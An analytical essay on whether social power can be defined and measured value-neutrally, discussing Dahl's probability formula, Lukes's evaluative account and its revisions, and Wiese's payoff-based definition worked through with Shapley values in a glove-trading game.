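# Can power be defined and measured without value judgements?

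## What power is said to be, and where values can enter

Power is a basic term of political science, sociology and economics, and since the 1950s researchers in these fields have tried to define it precisely enough to measure it. A measure is value-neutral if people who disagree about what is good or fair can all use it and get the same result. For example, two people of opposed politics could use it to study the same employer and worker, or the same parliament, and agree on who has power over whom and how much. The economist Harald Wiese (2012), in *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox*, thinks that anyone who talks about one person's power over another has to bring in a value judgement somewhere. Other theorists have proposed definitions meant to do without one.

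Suppose A pays B sixty euros to clean the gutters. B would not have done the work without the money, and A would not have paid without the work. Does A have power over B, because A got B to work, or does B have power over A, because B got A to pay? Wiese, who also uses a paid service as an example, observes that people do answer this in everyday speech, but only once they consider the price. If A got the work for "too little", they speak of exploitation by A. If B asked "too much" when A urgently needed the work, they speak of profiteering or extortion by B. To call sixty euros "too little" or "too much", a speaker needs another price to compare it with.

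### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is the ability to bring something about. Thomas Hobbes used the word in this sense when he described a person's power as the present means to some future apparent good, as did Hannah Arendt, who described power as the human ability to act in concert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) contrasts their definitions with rival ones that start from power-over, the power that one person or group has in relation to another. The political scientist Keith Dowding draws a similar distinction. According to *Power and luck* (2012), he defines "outcome power" as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about, and "social power" as the ability to do this by deliberately changing other people's incentives.

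Philosophers disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, holds that there is only one notion, power-to, and that power-over is a case of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think that the word has two different meanings and that it is a mistake to fit them into one account. This disagreement probably matters less for measurement than it seems to. Even if power-over is a kind of power-to, somebody still has to say which ability it is. The usual answers (getting B to do what B would not have done, or leaving B worse off than B would have been) require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The claim that B is able to clean gutters does not obviously need such a comparison.

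Another distinction cuts across this one. In a 1998 book on voting power that Wiese draws on, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover distinguish I-power (I for influence) from P-power (P for prize or payoff). A payoff is a number for how well a person fares in an outcome. Between two people, I-power is power over what the other does, and P-power shows in how well each of them fares. Either can easily occur without the other. In an example from David Baldwin's *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), A secretly controls the temperature in B's room and so gets B to take off a sweater. A has changed what B does, but B may be no worse off. Conversely, a factory can spoil the air of a village whose people go on doing exactly what they did before, only less comfortably.

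### Weber, Dahl and Goldman

Max Weber (1922) defined power as any chance, within a social relationship, of carrying through one's own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. Kirstein and Peiss (2013), in *Quantitative Machtkonzepte in der Ökonomik*, quote the German, in which the word *auch* ("even") shows that power can overcome resistance but doesn't require it. The usual English version has "despite resistance", and Baldwin notes that many readers take this phrase to rule out exchange, since people trade willingly. He thinks the contrast between willing and unwilling is a poor one anyway. Until the terms are known, a person has no settled will for someone else to override. Almost all college professors would refuse to work eight hours a day on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but almost all would agree to do it for a million.

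Most of the later argument depends on the definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957). His account concerns power over actions: the more A can bring B to do things that B "would not otherwise do", the more power A has over B.

In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman wanted a theory to help with both empirical questions, such as whether a "power elite" dominates a country, and normative ones, such as how equality of power relates to justice. In Wiese's report of his definition, Smith has power over Jones if and only if Smith has power with regard to issues that affect Jones's welfare. Goldman also recognised power over behaviour, but he thought that judging a person's overall power requires looking at welfare. In Steven Lukes's 1974 variant, A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests.

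### The comparison inside Dahl's definition

Weber's definition mentions a will and Goldman's mentions welfare. Dahl's mentions only behaviour, but the word "otherwise" in it refers to what people would have done in a different situation, which nobody can observe. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most would normally go straight ahead. In both cases an onlooker sees a command and then obedience, but only the policeman's command changes what drivers do.

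Dahl turned this into a formula. Let p₁ be the probability that B does some act x if A does w, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not do w. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that means, is

M = p₁ − p₂.

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl threatens to fail him if he does not read it, and the chance rises to ninety-nine in a hundred. M, Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat had made no difference to the chance, M would have been zero, even if Jones had read the book.

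In practice an observer often sees only one of the two situations. Dahl met this difficulty in a study with James March and a third colleague, Nasatir, that ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate's votes. If a bill's chance of passing is f when a senator works for it, a when he works against it and n when he does nothing, then his power is f − n when he supports a bill and n − a when he opposes one. The records contained votes for and against but did not show when a senator had done nothing, so n could not be estimated. Adding the two figures eliminates n: (f − n) + (n − a) = f − a. (The published ranking used a variant of this that compared senators in pairs.) But without n, the measure cannot distinguish influence from agreement, which Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. If a senator does nothing beforehand and then simply votes with the winning side, bills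 always pass when he votes for them and always fail when he votes against them. He therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value, without having influenced anybody.

### The exchange objection

Viktor Vanberg raised the difficulty about the gutters in a 1982 footnote, which Wiese takes up: in every exchange, both sides do something they would not have done without the other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that B cleans the gutters with probability 0.95 if A offers sixty euros and 0.05 if A does not, and that A pays sixty euros with probability 0.95 if B offers to do the work and 0.05 if B does not. By Dahl's formula, A's power over B is 0.90, and B's power over A is the same. If the probabilities stayed the same, so would these results, whether the going rate for gutters were thirty euros or three hundred, because the formula does not include the going rate.

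Baldwin accepts all this and does not think it counts against Dahl. In his example, A wants a loaf of bread and could pull out a gun, beg, offer a million dollars, or pay the marked price. Paying is probably the best option, and it gets the shopkeeper to do something he would not otherwise have done, so exchange is one form of power. In his later *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015), Baldwin adds that Dahl's concept implies nothing about B's preferences and is not zero-sum, so A can have power without B losing anything. The sociologist Peter Blau had worried that such a broad concept would confuse a customer who buys a ring from a jeweller with a gangster who takes it at gunpoint, so he restricted power to threats and punishments. Baldwin replies that one can still distinguish rewards from punishments within the broad concept.

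Baldwin seems right that the definition is coherent. But it implies that buyer and seller have power over each other in every ordinary purchase, so somebody who suspects that A underpaid learns nothing from it. Blau's restriction doesn't help either, because A threatened nobody. This person's question is about payoffs, and answering it requires a reference point, a situation to compare with the actual one. Dahl's definition already has a reference point (A does not act), but it is the wrong one for this question. Wiese claims that every fruitful definition of power-over needs a reference point, which may be a "usual", a "normal" or a "moral" situation. The usual price of cleaning gutters could be quite different from the moral price.

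### Four places for a value judgement

People who call power a value-laden idea can mean different things. Values can enter through the decision to study power, the definition, the settings of the measure, or the verdict someone draws from the result.

The decision to study power is the least troubling of these. Feminist theorists study it to understand and change the subordination of women, and democratic theorists have other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which such interests shape the concept of power that each group finds useful, and this is very likely true. But a hydrologist may measure a river because she wants to save a village, and someone who doesn't care about the village can still use her measurements. If her motive also changed what she counted as water, the problem would lie in her definition.

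No one denies that verdicts about power contain values, either. Kirstein and Peiss say that economists first do positive analysis, which describes, explains and predicts behaviour, and then normative analysis, which judges the predicted result by its efficiency or by how it distributes income. Parietti likewise wants to keep moral judgements about cases of power separate from the analysis of the concept. Someone who goes from "this employer has a lot of power over this worker" to "the law should curb it" has added a value judgement as a premise, and can say so openly.

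The dispute concerns the definition and the settings. A definition contains a value judgement if applying it requires deciding what is good or fair. The phrase "contrary to B's interests" may require such a decision, while "more probable than before" does not. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert aims for a wording that leaves open both how power relations proceed and how they should. He says an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine it.

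Even with such a definition, a researcher must choose the settings before calculating a number, which means deciding which situation counts as "otherwise", which acts matter and whose acts matter. When Kirstein and Peiss apply Dahl's definition to markets, they explain in parentheses that "otherwise" means the case in which the firms' market shares were more equal. Dahl's definition does not mention equality, so their choice of setting introduces it. They also describe the Lerner index, an older measure of a seller's market power, which is the price minus the cost of making one more unit, divided by the price. A seller who charges 10 when one more unit costs 6 to make scores 0.4. The index is zero under perfect competition, so perfect competition is its reference point. A socialist and a libertarian would both calculate 0.4, but they might not agree that it is an amount of power.

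Dahl imagined that he could get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while his neighbour could get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. He saw no general scale for deciding which father controls more, or for comparing 49 undergraduates with 49 senators. He left researchers to decide which acts and which people are comparable, according to the aims of each piece of research. He openly granted that these settings are "arbitrary", but no more so than other decisions about what belongs in one class. Wiese tends to treat "arbitrary" and "value-laden" as the same thing, which looks like a mistake. Comparing the sixty euros with whatever the neighbours paid last Tuesday would be arbitrary, but it requires no view about justice, and everyone who knows the setting will get the same figure. If the comparison is with a fair price, people who disagree about fairness will get different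 figures even when each of them applies the setting correctly.

### Two meanings of "symmetric"

A measure of power that treats people alike, whoever they are, looks like a good candidate for value-neutrality. Under such a measure, if A and B exchange places, their figures exchange places too. "Symmetric" could describe this property, but it could also describe a result in which A's power over B equals B's power over A. I will call the property "anonymity" and the result "balanced power".

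Dahl's formula is anonymous, since it contains probabilities and no names. Even so, applying it in the same way to two people can give very unequal results. Dahl's threat gave him a power of 0.98 over Jones. Suppose, in an invented addition to the example, that Jones threatens to write a bad review of the course, and that this raises the chance of Dahl dropping the book from 0.01 to 0.11. Jones's power over Dahl is then 0.10.

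Baldwin would object to comparing 0.98 with 0.10. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, he sees no way to say which of them has more power, because power has no common unit like money. Payoffs could put playing and raking on a single scale only if one person's payoff is comparable with another's, and Baldwin holds that social scientists are not entitled to make such comparisons, although people make them every day. Wiese's main example avoids most of this problem because it measures payoffs by the worth of goods that people buy and sell. Using an anonymous measure in that example, he finds that any two people who have anything to trade get the same figure for their power over each other, even a monopolist and one of his many customers. Anonymity cannot be the whole reason, because Dahl and Jones would then have come out equal as well.

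## Is the concept of power itself evaluative?

A measure can treat everyone alike and still contain a value judgement if the concept it measures contains one. The political theorist Steven Lukes thinks the concept of power does. In a 1974 essay, reprinted in *Power* (Lukes 2005), he calls power "ineradicably value-dependent", meaning that both its definition and every use of that definition depend on values. He later adds that reasonable people who disagree morally and politically may agree about the facts of a case and still disagree about where power lies. If that is true of every case, no measure of power can be value-neutral.

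### Lukes's argument of 1974

Lukes starts from the fact that people affect one another constantly, mostly in trivial ways, so a concept of power needs a criterion for picking out the effects that matter. His own criterion was that A exercises power over B only when A affects B in a way that harms B's interests. He then argues that "interests" is an evaluative word. Someone who says that a policy is in B's interest has given a reason for adopting it, even if other reasons outweigh it, and people with different politics have different ideas of what B's interests are. Applying the definition requires choosing between these ideas, and therefore taking a moral or political position.

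Lukes describes three such positions, "extremely crudely" in his words. A liberal takes people as they are and identifies their interests with the policy preferences they show by taking part in politics. A reformist also identifies interests with what people want, but thinks that the political system ignores some wants, and so includes hidden or deflected ones. A radical thinks that people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against them, and in such cases identifies their interests with what they would want if they were able to choose.

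Lukes pairs each conception with a way of studying power. In a study of New Haven in the 1950s, Dahl recorded who got their way in decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and found that the winners varied by issue. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can stop a matter from coming to a decision, so they also looked for grievances that never became public issues. Lukes wanted to include cases in which people have no grievance because someone has shaped what they want.

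His best case comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, did not act until 1962. For much of that time, US Steel took very little observable action. Its executives agreed with campaigners that air pollution was terrible, but neither supported nor opposed a law.

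How much power US Steel seems to have had over the people of Gary depends on what an observer counts. An observer who counts only victories in open disputes finds little, since for years there was hardly a dispute to win. One who also counts thwarted complaints finds more, because this includes the campaigners' complaints. One who asks what residents would have chosen with better information and a real choice also includes people who had never complained.

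### When a concept is essentially contested

Lukes concludes that power is an "essentially contested concept". The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced this term in a 1956 paper for concepts whose users inevitably go on disputing their proper use. Among other conditions, such a concept must be appraisive, meaning that applying it credits something with a kind of worth. It must have several parts, which rival users can rank differently, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. The rivals must also know that others dispute their use, and they must all look back to an original example that they admire. Democracy fits these conditions rather well. People usually mean it as praise when they call a country democratic, they disagree about whether elections or equality matters more, and both sides tend to trace their views to the same revolutions.

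Power fits Gallie's account less well. It has no admired original, and a person who says that the Mafia is powerful in a town is not praising it. Appraisal is also one of Gallie's conditions, so someone has to show that a concept is evaluative before calling it essentially contested. Decades of quarrelling over the word "power" cannot show this. Lukes argues in the right order, since he thinks that people contest the concept of power because it depends on values. But his argument then depends entirely on his definition and his claim about interests.

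Critics have also complained that Lukes cannot consistently call power a contested concept and claim that his own view of it is superior. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (2009), a critique of his book, offers a reading on which he can. On this reading, rival conceptions of power remain evaluative, but their descriptive accuracy and explanatory scope can be assessed to some degree. This position seems consistent. If Crenson's method uncovers something about Gary that Dahl's would have missed, it is better in a way that a liberal can recognise too. But for the same reason, this kind of superiority does not depend on radical values.

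### Power that helps people

Lukes has since withdrawn the definition. Teachers, therapists and orchestra conductors have power over other people, often to those people's benefit. The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg adds mothers, who may use their power to increase their children's own abilities. Peter Morriss treats power as an ability, whoever gains from it. By 2005 Lukes agreed that defining power by harm to interests had been a mistake, because one can be powerful by advancing other people's interests, and because power is a capacity that its owner may never use. On his revised definition, power in social life is the ability to bring about significant effects, specifically by furthering one's own interests or by affecting those of others, for better or worse. Harm to interests now belongs to domination, which is one kind of power. (The bookseller Hugendubel lists a newer edition that still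 includes the 1974 text, with a fresh introduction by Lukes on the power debate today.)

This also narrows the conclusion. Lukes still sometimes says that the meaning of "power" is contested, but the claim he argues for at length in 2005 is about power as domination.

Lukes's retreat also weakens his objection to the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who reserved "power" for the use of authoritative decisions to further collective goals. Lukes objected that this definition excludes coercion and exploitation from the study of power. But his own 1974 definition excluded cooperation in the same way, and he classed it as "influence" instead. He saw no harm in this, since Parsons could still say everything he wanted about cooperation in the new vocabulary. Parsons could have replied that his readers still had the word "coercion", so insofar as both are right, they disagree about which facts should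 get the more impressive name, "power".

Other theorists have tried to define power without evaluative terms. Felix Oppenheim wanted to define the main concepts of political science in descriptive language, so that people of any moral outlook could use them and then argue about values openly. Dowding also defends a definition of power without normative terms. Lukes disagrees with him about which cases count as power. Suppose a town built a road past A's shop for its own reasons, and A, who wanted the road, did nothing. Dowding and the political philosopher Brian Barry would call A lucky rather than powerful. Lukes thinks such cases may or may not be among the most effective forms of power. Which they are probably depends on a question of fact, whether the town would have built the road if A had opposed it. If it would not have, A had an ability that A did not need to use. Someone could still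 refuse to call this ability power, but it would be odd to refuse on moral grounds.

### Power and responsibility

Even a definition that does not mention interests might involve value judgements about responsibility. Lukes holds that the point of locating power is to assign responsibility for what happens. He thinks a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists did not know of the danger, because they could have found out. But he thinks cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone thought smoking might be harmful.

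Lukes applies the same idea to inaction. There are countless things that US Steel did not do. To pick out its silence on pollution, an observer needs what Lukes calls a "baseline of expectation", against which the silence counts as something the company could have avoided and has to answer for. People who expect different things of companies will presumably have different baselines.

Morriss sees a looser connection between power and responsibility. People can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked power, as a suspect does with an alibi, but whoever praises or blames them looks at what they did or failed to do. Lukes replies that this does not go far enough, because deciding who is powerful already means choosing which of many influences to attend to. For measurement, it seems better to follow Morriss and identify power before assigning responsibility. If an observer has to settle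 who is responsible before saying who has power, the finding about power cannot be evidence about responsibility, which is how Lukes wants to use it. In the cigarette case, an observer can report that the companies' product killed people, that the companies could have stopped selling it, and that they could not have known at the time that it was deadly. People who disagree about blame, or about the word "power", can accept all three claims.

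### Reading interests off preferences

Lukes's revised definition still contains the word "interests". The obvious way to make the definition neutral is to equate B's interests with B's preferences. Two people who disagree about what is good for B can still agree on what B prefers, which is a question of fact. Lukes would answer that this is the liberal conception of interests, and so already a political choice. That is true if somebody claims that satisfying preferences is all that matters. But a researcher can stipulate that a figure measures how A's conduct affects the satisfaction of B's preferences, and let readers decide whether they care about that effect.

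Lukes's better reply is that preferences can be products of power. He suggests that "the supreme exercise of power" is getting people to have the desires one wants them to have. An observer who takes the absence of grievances for real agreement has ruled out manipulated agreement by definition. The social theorist Jon Elster describes a related process, adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust their desires to their circumstances. This can be sensible, but Elster is concerned with the cases in which people do not do it autonomously. Lukes mentions a report, taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, about Indian widows who had come to see themselves as their society saw them, always in relation to men.

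A measure of power based on people's preferences can show a decrease when power has in fact increased, because people can become content with the limits placed on them. Suppose A forbids his wife B to work outside the home. At first she values a job at 10 and staying at home at 4, so the ban leaves her worse off by 6. Years later she has got used to it, and she values staying at home at 9 and a job at 3. She would now stay at home even without the ban, so by her present preferences it no longer leaves her worse off. The measure would show A's power over her falling from 6 to 0, whereas Lukes would probably say that it had become complete.

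### Finding out what people would have wanted

Part of this problem can be solved without a view about what is good for B. Whether A's conduct changed what B wants is a question about causes. Lukes notes that getting B to "do" something includes getting B to think, want or feel something, and with that extension Dahl's formula covers the case. Suppose that B is content at home with probability 0.9 after years of A's ban, and would have been content there with probability 0.3 without it. A's power over her contentment is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, whether or not contentment at home is a good thing.

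The 0.3 is hard to find. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, warned that an analyst who can assign a class its "real" interests can attribute any disagreement from that class to false consciousness. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people do not behave as a theory of their interests predicts, the theory may be wrong.

Lukes answers that there is indirect evidence. We can observe what people do when pressure on them lifts, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a way out. In India, lower castes have often adopted Brahmin customs in order to rise, although the caste system forbids this in theory, and many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered hope of escape from caste discrimination. This is evidence against the view of some outsiders that the caste system reflects a genuine agreement on values. Crenson's comparison provides similar evidence,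 since people much like those of Gary acted sooner in a city that no single company dominated. Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive, but Dahl had the same weakness when he could not tell what would have happened if a senator had done nothing.

There may also be fewer contented subordinates than it seems. The political scientist James Scott studied slaves, serfs, untouchables and peasants, and argued that they deferred in public mostly out of prudence. In private they told subversive stories and imagined the social order reversed. If he is right, a researcher who could listen in private would find ordinary preferences and grievances, and would need no theory of real interests. Lukes accepts much of Scott's evidence but points out that it comes from openly coercive societies. Where coercion is milder or harder to see, people may be more likely to consent or resign themselves.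 He also thinks pretence and acceptance can coexist, even in the same person.

### Which of B's possible lives counts

Good evidence that B would have wanted a job if A had not forbidden it does not establish that a job is in her interest, because everyone's wants are shaped by something. The philosopher Charles Taylor gives the example that people generally come to like the food they ate as children, and it would be silly to call this domination by their culture. To distinguish A's ban from a childhood diet, a researcher has to decide which influences distort a person's wants and which merely form them.

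In 1974 Lukes held that B herself identifies her real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, independently of A's power. This looks circular, because on his definition at the time nobody could identify A's power without already knowing B's interests. One can avoid the circularity by removing all of A's influence, whether or not it counts as power. But B would still be shaped by her parents, her school and perhaps a religion. She would have wanted a job with one upbringing and to enter a convent with another. Evidence can show what B would want in each of these lives, but not in which of them she would see her interests clearly.

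A researcher could openly choose a baseline, such as what women of B's background want if they have finished secondary school. Anyone could then calculate the same figure. But it would measure A's influence against the effects of secondary schooling, and someone who distrusts the schools would not accept it as a measure of harm to B.

Lukes considers several ways of settling the question. He takes from Spinoza the idea that domination makes people less free to live as their own nature and judgement dictate, and then asks what a person's nature dictates. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen answer with capabilities that matter in any human life. Others appeal to a person's identity. Under what Lukes calls the minimal view of freedom, the origin of people's preferences does not matter so long as nobody interferes with their acting on them. He finds that the plausible answers do not reduce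 to one, which is why he maintains that domination is essentially contested.

He seems to be right about this, whatever one thinks of Gallie's other conditions. A defender of the minimal view and a follower of Nussbaum could agree on every probability in B's case and still disagree about whether A dominates her. Once B is content, the defender of the minimal view has little reason to say that A does, but the follower of Nussbaum may well say so. No further observation of B would settle their disagreement.

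### How much power

Lukes thinks that values are also unavoidable when people ask who has more power overall. He had once tied every use of the concept to value assumptions, but in 2005 he grants that whether a certain agent can bring about a certain outcome is a clear-cut question. The answer still depends on conjectures about other circumstances and may turn out wrong. In his view, values enter when people add powers up. He says that a judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than a judge who can choose among a wider range of lesser sentences. Anyone who agrees has weighted the sentences by their importance, which for Lukes means their effects on interests.

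Some comparisons avoid this. If A can bring about everything that B can and more besides, Lukes allows that A's power exceeds B's. To put it mathematically, let w(x) be the weight, greater than zero, that an observer gives to outcome x, and let an agent's power be the sum of the weights of all the outcomes that the agent can bring about:

P(A) = Σ w(x), for every x within A's reach.

If A's list of outcomes contains all of B's and at least one more, then P(A) is greater than P(B) whatever the weights. If each list contains an outcome that the other lacks, some weights put A ahead and others put B ahead. Suppose one mayor can close a library and a pool, and a second mayor can close only a hospital. With equal weights, the first mayor has twice as much power as the second. If the hospital has a weight of 5 and the library and pool have a weight of 1 each, the second mayor has two and a half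 times as much power as the first.

Real agents are mostly like the mayors, so comparisons that need no weights leave many cases undecided. An observer could keep their own values out of the calculation by asking the residents how much they care about each building and using the answers as weights. But the residents may disagree, and someone has to decide how to combine their answers. Their answers may also have adapted to their circumstances, if people who have never had a decent hospital do not expect one.

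### One word with several uses

Lukes offers four possible explanations for the long disagreement about power, and sees some merit in each. The word may have several meanings. The things it refers to may have no single feature in common, as Wittgenstein thought was true of games. Different uses may belong to different activities, each with its own rules for the word. Or power may be a single concept that is essentially contested.

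Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, thinks that Lukes moved in the right direction but should have accepted a plurality of concepts. For Haugaard, "power" refers to a family of concepts that includes power-to, power-over, empowerment, legitimate power and domination. He treats each as a tool, to be judged by how useful it is for a given purpose rather than by whether it captures the essence of power. He denies that this means "anything goes", since people still have to justify their usage. He thinks the worst confusion in the literature has come from mixing the word's analytic use in sociology with its use in normative political theory.

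Some of the standard disagreements about who has power seem to arise because people want to know different things, so their answers can differ without contradicting each other. Barry observed that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. Morriss points out that a democrat worried about a society's practices wants to know different things about it than the CIA does. The CIA's list of powerful people might include a customs officer who can let a crate through, while the democrat's might include a newspaper owner whom no voter can remove.

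We can test whether a disagreement is of this kind by giving each use of "power" its own name and seeing what disagreement remains. If Parsons says "collective authority" and Lukes says "domination", much of their quarrel over the definition disappears. The rest is partly empirical. Parietti holds that the disagreement between pluralists and radicals was about questions such as who the powerful are and how they exercise their power. New names do not help in the same way in the case of A and his contented wife, because the parties can drop the word "power" entirely and still disagree about whether the ban is against her interests.

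Lukes would add a political reason why the argument persists. He says that how people think about power may help to maintain existing power structures or to undermine them. If everyone in a town looks for power only in open disputes, a company like US Steel can hold power there unnoticed for years. This gives people a good reason to argue over what the word means, and may well explain why they do. But a definition can have political effects without containing a political judgement. Counting the winners of open disputes requires no view about who ought to win them, and if this method did hide US Steel's influence in Gary, a supporter of the company could discover that as well as a critic could.

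## Power as gain and loss against a fair outcome

Someone who suspects that A paid B too little for cleaning the gutters wants to know how each of them fared. Wiese has a payoff-based definition of power for such questions. On this definition, person 1 has power over person 2 if 1 is better off and 2 is worse off than in a "normal" or "ethical" situation. (A companion definition concerns actions: 1 has power over 2 if 1 can induce 2 to do something that is not normal or ethical.) An observer calculates two differences:

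D₁ = 1's actual payoff − 1's payoff in the reference situation

D₂ = 2's actual payoff − 2's payoff in the reference situation

Person 1 has power over person 2 when D₁ is positive and D₂ is negative. If a fair price for the gutters is eighty euros and A paid sixty, A is twenty euros better off than in the fair situation and B is twenty euros worse off, so A has power over B. If the fair price is forty euros, the signs reverse and B has power over A.

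Wiese points to earlier writers who used differences in a similar way. The peace researcher Johan Galtung defined violence in 1969 as the cause of the difference between the potential and the actual. He and a colleague, Hoivik, later measured this as the average number of years of life that a person loses because of how a society distributes medical and social resources. For the sociologist David Willer, one sign that 1 has power over 2 is that 1 benefits more. Counting every difference in benefit as power in effect makes equal benefit the reference point, even though Willer's comparison seems to need no reference situation.

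### From a coalition function to payoffs

To apply the definition, an observer needs to know the actual payoffs. Wiese calculates them with cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics that works out what each person can expect. The calculation starts from a coalition function, a table of what each group of people could obtain by itself, called the group's worth.

Wiese (2010), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, explains this with gloves. A pair of gloves is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose player 1 has a left glove, and players 2 and 3 have a right glove each. Nobody can make a pair alone, and players 2 and 3 cannot make one together, so the worth in each case is 0. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 1, as are players 1 and 3. All three together are also worth only 1, because one right glove is left over. In general, a group's worth is the number of its left gloves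 or the number of its right gloves, whichever is smaller.

The coalition function contains no payoffs for individuals. To get these, one needs a solution concept, which is a rule that turns a coalition function into payoffs. Wiese mostly uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Imagine that the players enter a room one after another, and that each gets whatever he adds to the worth of the people already there. What a player adds depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. With three players there are six:

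| Order of entry | Player 1 (left glove) adds | Player 2 (right glove) adds | Player 3 (right glove) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If player 1 enters first, he adds nothing, and whoever comes next completes the pair. In the other four orders there is already a right glove in the room when player 1 arrives, so he completes the pair himself. For n players, the formula is

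Shᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(people in the room after i enters) − v(people in the room before)],

where v is the coalition function, n! is the number of orders, and the sum runs over all of them.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The payoffs add up to the worth of the whole group. Two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same payoff. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. And if people play two games, their payoffs from the combined game are the sum of their payoffs from each. The rule is anonymous, since a player's payoff depends on what he can add and not on his name. Player 1 gets four times as much as player 2 only because his glove is scarcer.

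### One seller and four buyers

In Wiese's main example, player 1 has the only left glove and players 2 to 5 have a right glove each. Player 1 adds nothing only when he comes first, which happens in a fifth of the 120 orders, so his payoff is 4/5. A right-glove holder adds something only when player 1 comes first and that holder comes second. The probability of that is 1/5 × 1/4, so each of the four gets 1/20.

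Wiese interprets these figures as the result of a sale. If the Shapley value predicts the market well, player 1 sells his glove for 4/5, and each right-glove holder has a one in four chance of buying it. The buyer completes a pair worth 1, pays 4/5 and keeps 1/5. Before the sale, each can therefore expect 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

For his fair outcome, Wiese takes an equal split of the gain between player 1 and the person who happens to buy the glove, say player 2. These two would get 1/2 each, and the other three would get nothing. The differences are

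D₁ = 4/5 − 1/2 = +3/10

D₂ = 1/20 − 1/2 = −9/20,

so player 1 has power over player 2. Wiese notes that this agrees with intuition, and it does seem right that a monopolist should have power over his customer.

But the −9/20 overstates player 2's loss. It subtracts the 1/2 he would get if he were certain to trade from the 1/20 he can expect when he has only a chance of trading. Wiese explains elsewhere in the textbook that the Shapley value of the glove game is an expected payoff, calculated before anyone knows who will find a trading partner. Because of this mismatch, players 3, 4 and 5 come out better off than in the fair outcome, while player 2 comes out worse off. Each of the three has an actual payoff of 1/20 and a fair payoff of 0, a gain of 1/20. By the definition, each of them has power over player 2, although they have done nothing to him.

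Wiese does not correct for this, but the correction is simple. After the sale, player 2 has 1/5 instead of the 1/2 he would have had at the fair price, so he has lost 3/10, which is what player 1 has gained. Before the sale, each of the four possible buyers expects 1/20, but would expect 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 if the glove were going to sell at the fair price. Each is therefore worse off by 3/40, and the four losses again add up to 3/10. In both calculations, player 1 still has power over whoever loses, and players 3, 4 and 5 no longer have power over anybody.

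### Changing only the norm

The equal split between seller and buyer is a fairness norm, a rule about what each party ought to get, and people could reasonably prefer other norms. The table below uses the same five people, gloves and actual payoffs as Wiese's example and changes only the outcome that counts as fair. The seller's +3/10 is Wiese's figure, and the others follow from his example by subtraction.

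| Outcome that counts as fair | Seller | Each possible buyer, before the sale | Actual buyer, after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer split the gain equally | +3/10 | −3/40 | −3/10 |
| All five people share equally | +3/5 | −3/20 | 0 |
| Competitive outcome | −1/5 | +1/20 | +1/5 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone might favour equal shares for all five because luck alone decided who had the left glove. By that norm everyone should get 1/5, and the seller's gain is twice as large as before. Each possible buyer expects 3/20 less than a fair share. After the sale, however, the actual buyer has exactly his fair share of 1/5, so the seller no longer has power over him. The seller does have power over the three who went without a glove, since each has nothing and should have had 1/5. So even people who agree on the norm can get different answers if one calculates before the sale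 and the other afterwards.

In the competitive outcome, the seller gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. If the glove were about to sell for 0.9, the buyer would keep 0.1 and the other three would get nothing. Any of those three could then offer 0.95, which would make both him and the seller better off. The same is possible at any price below 1. The "core" of a game is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by its own means, and the competitive outcome is the only one in the core of this game. An observer who thinks that people are entitled to the competitive price will conclude that the seller got 1/5 too little. This reverses the direction of power, so that the buyers have power over the monopolist. Although this sounds strange, the Lerner index also uses competition as its reference point.

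The last row applies to anyone who thinks the Shapley value is itself a fair division because it pays people according to what they add. On that view, the actual payoffs and the fair payoffs are the same, so nobody in the example has power over anybody. Wiese mentions that some people interpret cooperative game theory only normatively, although he thinks most of his own examples are better understood as descriptions.

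If a norm amounts to a fair price p for the glove, then after a sale at 4/5 the seller's difference is 4/5 − p and the buyer's is p − 4/5. The seller has power over the buyer if p is below 4/5, the buyer has power over the seller if p is above 4/5, and neither has power if p equals 4/5. In a simple sale, then, having power over someone means getting the better side of an unfair price. People who speak of exploitation or profiteering were already saying this, and the definition adds only the size of the difference.

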